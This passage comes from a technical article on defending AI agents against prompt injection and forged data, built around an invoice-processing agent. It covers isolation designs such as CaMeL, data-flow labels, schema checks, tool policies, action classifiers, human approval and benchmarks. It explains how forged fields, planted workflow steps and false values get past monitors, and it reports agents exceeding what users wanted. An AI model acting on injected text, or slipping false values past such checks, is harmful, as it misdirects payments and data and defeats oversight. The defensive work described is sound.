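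When an employee asks for an invoice to go through the workflow, the controller passes the request to the privileged model, which sends back an instruction to read the invoice and store it under a name such as `$INVOICE`. The controller does this and reports only that the step is finished. The privileged model then requests the order number from `$INVOICE`. The controller gives the invoice text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$ORDER_NUMBER`. When the privileged model calls the purchase-order tool with `$ORDER_NUMBER`, the controller inserts the real value. The privileged model can choose each step as it goes, but it receives only the variables' names, not their contents, so a workflow planted in the notes never reaches it.

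Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer belongs to the set and show it to the privileged model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use this to find invoices in a folder. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. At worst, an attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by supplying a real invoice.

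The quarantined model should receive only what it needs. In Dongol's analysis, an injection in this design can only corrupt an answer, but the corrupted answer may depend on anything in the query. If the query contains a confidential price list as well as the invoice, an injection could put the prices into a variable that the agent later sends to the supplier.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection would fail if a single programming mistake passed untrusted text to the privileged model, or if a user pasted an outsider's text into a request, since the design trusts everything the user types.

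### Why a safe plan can carry a false value

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address in text that an attacker may have altered. If the attacker has changed the address, the assistant follows the plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

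The invoice agent would have this problem if the company let it pay small invoices itself. Its plan might look like this:

```python
invoice = read_invoice(invoice_id)
details = quarantined_model(
    "Find the order number and bank account", invoice)
order = find_purchase_order(details.order_number)
pay_supplier(account=details.account, amount=order.total)
```

Nothing in the invoice can add a fifth call, but the third call uses whatever order number the invoice gives, and the last call pays whatever account it gives. The attacker may not even need an injection, because if a fraudulent invoice prints the wrong account number, the quarantined model can copy it correctly and the agent will still pay the wrong person. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses a similar invoice to show that a plan can follow the user's intended steps and still deliver an attacker's value to a sensitive tool.

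The plan determines which variable goes into which tool, but an outsider can still determine what the variable contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds that even the order of actions is guaranteed only if the quarantined model controls no part of it. For example, if the plan is to pay an invoice immediately whenever the quarantined model classifies it as urgent, a supplier can influence which branch the agent takes.

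### Labelling values by origin

The DeepMind system, called CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds data-flow tracking. The privileged model writes its plan as code in a restricted form of Python, like the example above, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a capability records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a policy for that tool.

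The policy for the payment tool could require the account number to come from the company's own supplier register. The account number in `details` comes from the invoice, so the interpreter would refuse the call or ask a person to approve it. Because this check depends only on the number's origin, it works whether the number is false because of an injection, a mistake by the quarantined model or ordinary fraud.

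Labels have to survive processing, or a summary of an untrusted email would count as trusted. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, gives each result the lowest level of trust among everything that contributed to it. In simplified notation, with T for the level of trust:

T(result) = min(T(input₁), …, T(inputₙ), T(tool), T(condition))

A step's condition is any data that decided whether the step would run. Security researchers call this data's influence on the step an implicit flow. A payment of a fixed amount to a fixed account can still be unsafe if an outsider's text determines whether the agent makes it.

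Under this rule, the invoice agent may not use the total on the purchase order for a payment, even though the total comes from the company's own records. The supplier's invoice determined which order the agent fetched, so the total inherits the invoice's low trust. This restriction is sensible because the supplier could have given the number of a larger order. The employee could avoid the problem by putting the order number in the request, which the system trusts. The plan could then use that number to look up the supplier's account.

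CaMeL checks each tool call just before the agent makes it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, models every path the plan could take and checks them all before any tool runs. One of its example rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data. If a path breaks a rule, the system describes that path to the planner and asks for a new plan. This feedback contains no outside text because no tool has run yet.

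SPA also checks the plan before anything runs, but rejects a failed plan without letting the planner try again. Girrens and Wang worry that a planner could otherwise revise an unsafe plan until one version passed. Both systems depend on people writing the right policies. If no policy requires account numbers to come from a trusted source, the payment will go through even when the account number is correctly labeled as untrusted.

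### What happened to the 108 forged-data attacks

Choi and colleagues also tried their forged-data attacks on agents with isolation. They tested three configurations of CaMeL, as well as IsolateGPT, which they class as a plan-then-execute defence. IsolateGPT separates a planner from executors that make the planned calls.

| Design | System tested | Can an invoice add a step? | Can it supply a false account number? | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
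|---|---|---|---|---|
| No isolation | Ordinary agent | Yes | Yes | 49.1% |
| Fixed plan | IsolateGPT | No | Yes | 40.7% |
| Two models | CaMeL without policies | No | Yes | 25.0% |
| Two models and labels | CaMeL, normal mode | No | Not if the policy forbids it | 23.1% |
| Two models, labels and implicit flows | CaMeL, strict mode | No | Not if the policy forbids it | 0.0% |

The two middle columns are inferred from the designs, and the last gives test results. IsolateGPT stopped nine more attacks than the ordinary agent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choi and colleagues suspect that an executor that only has to run a planned call pays closer attention to the structure of the response. CaMeL without policies did better because it kept outside text in variables, but the forgeries could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong value.

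The result for normal mode is weak evidence about data-flow tracking, because the software had a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's response, it dropped the label that marked the value as untrusted, so the value passed the policy check. Choi and colleagues reported this to CaMeL's developers. Because of the bug, the gap between normal and strict mode also does not show how much tracking implicit flows contributes.

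Strict mode stopped all 108 attack attempts, although the true success rate for attacks like these could still be about 3%. Its agent completed only 36.5% of the 96 ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. The interpreter enforces its rules in code, which is a stronger reason for confidence than the test result. But an error in the code or the policies can remove that protection, as normal mode showed.

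The same test cannot show how much isolation helps against planted instructions, because its model, GPT-5.2, already resisted almost all of AgentDojo's instruction attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from other models. Across the five models it tested in multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no isolation and 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL.

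### Text that crosses between agents or sessions

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way for outside text to reach a planner even when every agent uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, one agent reads a database of job applicants, a second coordinates the work, and a third sends messages. The coordinating agent correctly handles the database text as an untrusted variable, but then inserts a summary of it into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the database thus reaches the messaging agent's planner, which adds an email to an outside address.

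The same failure could occur when an invoice agent sends a separate email agent the instruction "send this summary to purchasing". Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-CaMeL sends the instruction and the outside text through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner gets only the instruction. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer ordinary tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

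Stored notes can also carry outside text past the boundary, as when the invoice agent saves a supplier's sentence and loads it the next day as system text. SPA stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description, such as "invoice from Acme". When a step needs the contents, the program fetches them with the label still attached. In tests with data-flow checks on, later plans retrieved an earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available, so planners can often reuse stored material without reading it.

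### What the data-flow checks cost

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with and without these checks, using a small OpenAI model as the planner. It completed 53.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without the checks and 29.0% with them. About 53% of all runs ended because the checks rejected the plan, usually for passing a tool's untrusted output to an action that required trusted input.

In return, the checks stopped four of the 949 attacks. The fixed plan had already defeated the other 945, because the attacks in this test mainly planted instructions. The checks matter most against false values, which the test did little to examine, so the small gain does not mean they are useless.

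Some of the loss comes from unnecessarily coarse rules. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling each field separately, setting different requirements for different arguments, and raising a value's trust level after it passes a specific check. A purchase order's total could then be trusted even though its product descriptions came from a supplier.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that reduces the loss of utility by hiding untrusted results in variables only when showing them would restrict the agent's later actions. FIDES can also make a quarantined model answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo when suitable policies were on. With policy checks off, it reduced utility by only 6.3% compared with a basic agent, so most of the loss probably comes from what the policies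 forbid rather than from the added complexity.

### Do narrow agents lose less?

Defenders of isolation reply that it takes little away from many agents, because they do only a few fixed jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email and calendar assistant should rarely need untrusted text to determine its actions or their order. A sufficiently flexible plan would therefore reduce the assistant's usefulness only slightly, though they did not measure this.

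Two benchmarks support the argument about plans. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They then built 60 tasks that all require such a change, for example because a website asks the agent to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested, while three of those models completed 52% to 60% without a defence. The new benchmark deliberately contains only the hardest kind of task for a fixed plan, so it shows what such a plan cannot do but not how often companies need such tasks done.

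The argument is much weaker for data-flow tracking. Almost all AgentDojo tasks have predictable steps, yet strict CaMeL completed only 36.5% of the tasks that Choi and colleagues ran. Only six tasks need replanning, so that need could explain at most six of the 48 tasks it lost. Choi and colleagues had also extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer, which may have added to the loss because many ordinary tasks end with telling the user what an outsider wrote.

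One of AgentDojo's tasks suits a fixed plan but can still fail a data-flow check. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. Li, Wen and colleagues point out that the agent can predict both calls from the request, first to read the file and then to send the money. But the recipient and the amount are in the file, and CaMeLoT's example rule forbids a payment that takes either from an untrusted source. Under that rule, an agent built only to pay bills this way could not do its job.

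A benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to how a single workflow will perform. If the plan and policies are the same every morning, the check will usually accept all of the company's invoices or none of them, and developers can find out which before deploying the agent. They may then be able to redesign the job so that sensitive values come from trusted sources. None of these evaluations measured a company's own fixed workflow before and after such a change, so the defenders' reply is plausible but untested for the agents it describes.

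### Jobs whose steps may change

Some jobs are mostly predictable but need a different step when something goes wrong. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 works, found that most defences cannot support tasks that depend on what the agent reads. Ten of the works rely on the user to confirm or state what the agent should do, which makes the agent less automatic.

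*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) allows limited changes to a plan without showing the planner any outside text. When a step fails, the agent running it selects a reason from a fixed list. The planner receives only that reason, chooses from a set of permitted repairs, and submits the revised plan to a policy check. For example, if the invoice agent could not find a purchase order, the planner might receive a reason such as missing information and add a request to the purchasing department. The planner would not receive the supplier's explanation of why the order was missing.

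Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on their own benchmark, in which one of several cooperating agents is malicious. With two GPT-5.6 models, Kaer blocked 92.3% and 88.0% of attacks, compared with 35.0% and 47.8% for an undefended system. It completed about 65% of ordinary tasks with each model. Most of the successful attacks used agents' outputs that Kaer had not verified. Adding a check by a language model stopped many of these, but such a check can be fooled, unlike a rule about a value's origin.

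The loss of utility is easiest to accept when the steps are known in advance, sensitive values have a trusted source, and a person can handle whatever the system rejects. The original invoice workflow meets these conditions fairly well. It always uses the same three tools, its approver is fixed, and it makes no payment. Someone in accounts can handle a rejected invoice in a few minutes. If the agent also makes payments, it needs data-flow checks on the account and the amount. A high rejection rate may still cost less than one large payment to a fraudster.

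Isolation works poorly when an agent's task requires outside text to determine its actions. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent has to read the list to know which tools it needs, so anyone else who can add to the list can also give the agent tasks.

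## Checking markup and tool calls before they take effect

Isolation limits agents most when they have to read outside text to know what to do. A company that lets such an agent read this text can still use ordinary code to check the text before the model reads it and to check each tool call before it runs. Isolated agents need some of the same checks, because a safe plan can still contain a false value.

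Choi and colleagues tried four checks on the GPT-5.2 agent that forged data had fooled in about half of their attacks. Two apply to the agent's input: random identifiers on trusted fields, and Llama Prompt Guard 2, a model that looks for injected instructions. The other two apply to its output: the tool policies of *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), and AlignmentCheck, a model that reviews the agent's actions.

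| Check | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 53 of 108 (49.1%) |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 54 of 108 (50.0%) |
| AlignmentCheck | 49 of 108 (45.4%) |
| Random identifiers | 31 of 108 (28.7%) |
| Progent | 24 of 108 (22.2%) |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Only the last two checks made a clear difference, and the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance.

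### Removing delimiters from outside text

Escaping leaves a supplier's quotation marks and brackets in the text, where the model can still misread them, while sanitising deletes them. In the tests of models outside an agent, a sanitiser cut the success rate of forged JSON from 31.3–43.3%, depending on the model, to 0–3.0%. On web pages, it cut the attacks' success rate from 33.3–100% to 0–26.7%.

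Sanitising also damages ordinary content. The models' accuracy on harmless JSON questions fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%, and on web pages from 97.8–100% to 67.2–80.6%. Web addresses and file paths contain the same characters as the delimiters, and the sanitiser has to delete many kinds of character because models also mistake inexact delimiters for real ones. Choi and colleagues call sanitising impractical as a general defence.

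Deleting characters may still suit fields with a narrow format. An order number needs only letters, digits and a hyphen, so deleting everything else loses nothing. But deleting punctuation from a notes field would not stop a plausible request written in plain words.

### Unpredictable names for trusted fields

A harness can also leave the outside text alone and mark the real structure in a way that outsiders cannot predict. Choi's team added six random characters to every field name and told the model to trust only fields with the right ending. A delivery note might then reach the model like this:

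```json
{"supplier_q7m2xd": "Hill Ltd", "notes_q7m2xd": "Deliver to the north gate"}
```

The supplier wrote the note before the harness chose the characters, so a forged field inside it would have the wrong name. On JSON, this defence cut the attack success rate to between 0% and 3.0%, about as low as sanitising did. Four of the six models answered harmless questions about as accurately as before, but accuracy fell from 81.2% to 74.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 83.9% to 78.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On web pages, random identifiers stopped every attack as long as they stayed secret, so a harness should generate new ones at run time.

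With random identifiers, the full agent completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without them, but 28.7% of the attacks still worked. The successful attacks mostly involved tasks that use a whole list, such as adding up an account's transactions. The agent included the false entry in the total even though the entry's field names were wrong. A developer can avoid this mistake by having a program do the addition from the parsed records.

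Random names also need fields to attach to, so they cannot protect a page of prose or Markdown.

### Classifiers that look for injected instructions

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier, a model trained to tell injections from harmless text. It flagged 326 of AgentDojo's 935 instruction injections (34.9%) and none of the 108 forgeries, which do not look like instructions. Shi and colleagues also tested it and two other classifiers on AgentDojo, and all three missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

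*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic uses a classifier more cautiously in its coding agent. A probe scans each tool result before the model reads it. If the result looks like an injection, the probe leaves the text in place and adds a warning to the context. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the model still reads the injection and must heed the warning.

### A schema that rejects unknown fields

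After the model writes a tool call, code can compare it with the tool's schema. *Gecko* (2026), which presents a simulated environment for tool calls, lists what a rule-based validator can check: required fields, undeclared fields, types, numeric limits, permitted values and text patterns.

Many schemas don't check for undeclared fields. JSON Schema, the usual language for describing tool arguments, allows undeclared fields unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, collected the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 servers, and every one accepted undeclared fields.

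A strict schema for the invoice agent's approval tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^INV-[0-9]{6}$"},
    "order_number": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^PO-[0-9]{5}$"},
    "approver": {"enum": ["accounts_payable"]}
  },
  "required": ["invoice_id", "order_number", "approver"],
  "additionalProperties": false
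}
```

Suppose the model adds a comment to the call:

```json
{"invoice_id": "INV-004182", "order_number": "PO-20417",
 "approver": "accounts_payable", "comment": "Deliver on Tuesday"}
```

The validator rejects the call, whatever the comment contains, because the schema declares no `comment` field. Rejecting undeclared fields is the right defence against schema exploitation. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz applied this rule to the approved schemas, the check stopped all 207 calls that carried an added field.

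Now suppose the model leaves out the comment but gives the wrong purchase order, PO-20471 instead of PO-20417:

```json
{"invoice_id": "INV-004182", "order_number": "PO-20471",
 "approver": "accounts_payable"}
```

This call passes because the wrong number fits the pattern as well as the right one, and nothing in the schema connects an invoice to its order. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft of the standard, treats checks against outside data as out of scope. The developer has to write a separate check, such as one that looks up the order and confirms that it belongs to this supplier and matches the invoiced amount. Such a check would also catch mistakes the model makes without any injection.

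Some providers enforce a schema while the model is writing. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a mode that holds the output to the developer's schema, except when the model refuses or reaches its output limit. The harness should still validate the call, because the provider's guarantee does not cover changes that other software makes to the call later.

### Rebuilding the call

Several programs may parse a tool call before it reaches the tool, and they can interpret the same text differently. A check may then approve one call while the tool runs another. Zenity Labs recommends "canonical serialization", in which a trusted program rewrites the call and the harness discards the model's original text.

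Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a version of this. Their software parses the call once, keeps only the fields in the approved schema, checks the resulting object and gives that same object to the tool. If the tool runs elsewhere, the software sends the call in a standard form, with a cryptographic seal that covers the call and its ID.

None of 7,412 crafted inputs got past this defence, and it blocked none of 1,120 harmless calls. With one pairing of check and tool, 361 of the crafted inputs led to an unapproved action with no defence, and 352 did when the software only validated the call against its schema. Parsing the call once for the check but forwarding the original text stopped none of the 361, so the protection comes from running the checked object itself. The tested software did not check types, so a developer still needs the schema validator.

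Rebuilding a call guarantees that the tool runs the version that passed the check, but it doesn't correct mistakes in that version, such as the wrong purchase order.

### Listing which steps may come next

A planted step that emails a purchase order can pass all of these output checks because it is a well-formed call to a real tool. An allow-list of tools can stop it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends enforcing the list in a gateway, software between the agent and its tools, so that the agent cannot call an unlisted tool whatever the model outputs.

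Against workflow takeover, the list should also fix the order of the steps:

```yaml
allowed_next:
  start: [read_invoice]
  read_invoice: [find_purchase_order]
  find_purchase_order: [queue_for_approval]
  queue_for_approval: [read_invoice]
```

Before each call, the harness checks its own log for the last tool it ran and decides whether the new call may follow. It blocks an email after the purchase-order lookup. It also blocks an attempt to queue the invoice without that lookup, even if the model is acting on a forged record of one. If the agent also answers suppliers' questions, that job can have its own list of allowed call sequences, and the harness chooses which list to use based on the employee's request.

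None of the studies above tested a list like this against planted workflows. The case for it rests on how it works, since the code only compares tool names with a list that no supplier can edit and doesn't have to interpret any text. However, the list ignores the arguments passed to each tool. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that only chooses which tools an agent may use. That defence stopped fewer attacks and caused more ordinary tasks to fail, because it had to allow or block each tool completely.

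### Rules for tools and their arguments

A Progent policy is a list of rules written in JSON Schema. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. The invoice agent's policy could allow `queue_for_approval` only when the approver is `accounts_payable`. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns an error message by default so that the agent can continue with the rest of the job.

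Developers can write the rules by hand, or a language model can write them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The policy may need to change as the agent learns more, and by then an injection could influence the model that updates it. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent applies the update automatically only when

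A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update needs approval, either from a person or under a predefined rule, if the new policy would allow anything that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas by exact rules, checks this. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's instruction injections against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. The initial policy without updates reduced it to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

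The 22.2% that Choi and colleagues measured is much higher because their attacks used forged data instead of planted instructions. A planted instruction usually needs a tool call that the job does not require, and Progent blocks that call. Forged data puts a false value into an argument of a call that the job does require, so Progent can stop it only if a rule restricts that argument. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. In Choi and colleagues' test, the agent completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks with Progent, about five percentage points fewer than without it.

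### Classifiers that review actions

AlignmentCheck uses a language model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, given everything in the context. In the forged-data attacks, the agent was still doing what the user had asked, so its actions looked appropriate. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of these 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14. The other 13 explanations gave unrelated reasons, which could have misled the person deciding.

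Anthropic's classifier for reviewing Claude Code's actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The explanations therefore cannot influence its decision, and text planted in a tool result never reaches it directly. But the classifier also cannot trace where a value came from, so it would probably miss a wrong purchase order.

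Anthropic reports that this classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

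Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned. None of its injections succeeded against three Claude models protected by both the probe and the action classifier. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without those safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of what the safeguards add. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with full access, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. That drop is better evidence that reviewing actions can help, although OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

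### What a person sees before approving

Human approval is usually the last check, and it works only if the reviewer has information that the agent did not distort. In the attacks on coding agents, the approval prompts repeated the agents' mistaken accounts, so a developer who relied on the prompts would have judged the action on the same false premise as the agent.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed an approval screen that uses only what software has recorded. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only summary totals to an auditor. A supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless. The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction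 and shows that the file was built from raw rows.

The researchers tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
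| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the evidence. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

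Reviewers at work would probably do worse, because unsafe requests are rare and attention fades. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and Anthropic's classifier caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. The commands were visibly dangerous, so the 89% does not apply to a well-formed call with a false value.

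Some users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people deceived through an agent, recommends interrupting users with warnings and giving them facts that are easy to check.

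The invoice agent can meet these conditions because it asks for one approval per invoice and the company already holds the relevant facts. The approval screen should take the purchase order straight from the company's database and the list of completed steps from the harness's log. If a forged record made the model skip the lookup, the person in accounts would see that no lookup had taken place.

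### Evidence for Zenity's recommendations

Zenity Labs published its recommendations without test results. Other researchers have since tested some of them:

| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reject fields outside the schema | Tested: stopped all 207 calls with an added field |
| Rebuild the tool call with a trusted serializer | Tested: stopped all 7,412 crafted inputs, as part of a design that also drops unapproved fields |
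| Validate arguments and allow only known names and values | Partly tested: Progent's rules work this way, but 22.2% of forged-data attacks still succeeded |
| Separate reasoning from tool calls | Argument only, in the form Zenity describes; the tested isolation designs are stricter |
| Log every call and verify a checksum before running it | Argument only |

None of these tests used a planted workflow, so even the tested measures have no measured effect on workflow takeover itself.

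A checksum is a short value computed from a text to show whether the text has changed. It will still match if the check and the tool read the same text differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that in all of their attacks, the log recorded the approved call while the tool ran a different one. A harness should therefore compute the checksum from the rebuilt call, and log both what the check approved and what the tool received.

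## Testing an agent and reading the results

A company that relies on isolation or on checks of tool calls still has to test them in its own agent. So that a failed test harms nobody, it should use an isolated copy of the agent with the same model, harness version, settings, workflow file and permissions, but with invented invoices, test passwords and a mail server that delivers nothing. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a similar precaution. To test whether an agent would download and run an untrusted program, CAISI gave it a Linux system inside a container to stand in for the user's computer.

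### Following a marker through the harness

The study of twelve harnesses by Li and colleagues is a good template for such tests because it first checks whether text from a source reaches the model, and with which role. Neither result depends on the model's judgement. Their tool places a random marker in the source, starts the agent with an ordinary message such as "hello", and captures the request that the harness sends to the model. The message that contains the marker shows the role. A language model prepares each test, but it cannot report a false success because it never sees the marker and ordinary code looks for the match.

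To test how long the text lasts, the tool starts the agent three times, twice in the same project folder and once in a different one. A marker that appears all three times comes from a source that applies to everything the user does. If it appears in both launches in the first folder but not in the other folder, the source belongs to that project. If it appears only in the first launch, the source belongs to that session.

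For the invoice agent, a developer could put a different marker in the invoice's notes, the product descriptions on the purchase order, the agent's own notes on suppliers, and the workflow file. If the supplier's marker turns up in a system message, the harness has given outside text too much authority, and the developer can fix that without testing whether any model would obey the text. If the company uses isolation, any appearance of the supplier's marker in a request to the planner is a bug.

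### Loaded and followed

Li and colleagues then tested the 1,761 candidate paths along which copied text would gain a higher role or a wider scope. They ran the agent twice for each path, using an instruction that asked only for something visible and harmless, like a greeting in the response. In the first run, they checked whether the agent copied the instruction from the lower-ranked source into the higher-ranked one. For the second run, they deleted the original, so that any effect had to come from the copy, and gave the agent an unrelated job, such as summarising a project.

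With GPT-5.5, the instruction was loaded on 1,315 paths (75%), and the agent followed it on 1,034 (59%). The totals for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini were similar, but some harnesses changed considerably:

| Harness | Paths | Loaded, GPT-5.4 mini | Loaded, GPT-5.5 | Followed, GPT-5.4 mini | Followed, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 244 | 219 | 236 | 194 | 173 |
| Qwen Code | 55 | 55 | 55 | 32 | 42 |
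| Codex | 127 | 93 | 92 | 92 | 80 |
| All twelve | 1,761 | 1,284 | 1,315 | 1,028 | 1,034 |

In Goose, more planted text reached a trusted source with GPT-5.5 than with the smaller model, although Goose looks safer with GPT-5.5 if you read only the "followed" figures. In Qwen Code, every path was open with both models, and only the models' responses differed.

A defender should report the two counts separately because they call for different fixes. A developer can usually stop text from loading by changing the harness, for example by denying the agent write access to a file. The model still has some influence on this count because it copies the text in the first run. Whether the agent follows loaded text depends on the model, how much it reasons, where the text appears and what the user has asked for. Li and colleagues therefore treat the "followed" count as a reference, not as a measure of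 how many paths an attacker could use. A path that loads text remains open even if the model ignored the text during the test.

Li and colleagues' counts are also a lower bound. They used one simple template for the instructions, and a person could write more persuasive ones. Some paths failed to load because the source had room for a short marker but not a sentence, or because the source loads only when a certain setting is on. They also reviewed the 161 sources that their tool had excluded as impossible to control and found that five could carry instructions. A defender should find out why a path did not load before recording it as closed.

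For an agent with tools, developers need a third count of how often the harness ran the unauthorised step. If the model asks to email a purchase order and the harness refuses, the defence has worked even though the model failed. A developer can test that refusal without a model by using a short script that always requests a step outside the approved sequence. The harness's code should produce the same result every time, so one test for each rule is enough until the code changes. Measuring the model's behaviour takes many attempts because it varies from run to run.

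### What AgentDojo covers

Many of the success rates in earlier sections come from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced as a framework for testing agents that read untrusted data. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker's goals, such as sending money to a stranger. AgentDojo pairs every task with every goal in the same environment, so the original 97 tasks and 27 goals gave

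40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

for the workspace, Slack, travel and banking in that order. Version 1.2.1 has 949 cases, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and 560 of them are in the workspace. An overall average is therefore mostly a result for office tasks. A company whose agent handles payments should look at the 144 banking cases separately.

Code checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker's goal was met, mainly by comparing the environment before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. A company can likewise check the approval queue, the outgoing mail and the harness's log instead of asking a model what happened.

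AgentDojo does not test workflow takeover, because its tasks include no workflow file. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most popular benchmark for indirect prompt injection but notes that it runs entirely in simple Python simulations. Real products have more complicated tools and data.

Some of its scoring was also faulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that some injections overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, which made the task impossible whether or not the agent resisted. One check also failed an agent for sending two messages even though one was correct. After the researchers fixed such problems, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

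Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a bigger distortion in ASB, the second benchmark used to test Progent. ASB adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has selected, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When they let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Progent's large improvement on ASB may therefore be weak evidence of how well it protects agents that choose their own tools.

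A company's own test also needs a clear definition of an attack. Wang and colleagues propose asking what whoever wrote the text has the authority to decide. A supplier may set the amount on its own invoice, so if the agent reports an inflated amount, no injection has occurred, although the company still needs to catch the overcharge. A supplier has no authority to declare an invoice approved, add a step to the workflow or remove the purchase-order lookup, so these are suitable goals for a test attack.

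The test requests should be as vague as the ones employees make. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks succeeded much more often when the user didn't specify an action and the agent had to get it from the content it read. "Follow the steps in our invoice workflow" is a request of that kind.

### What zero successes can prove

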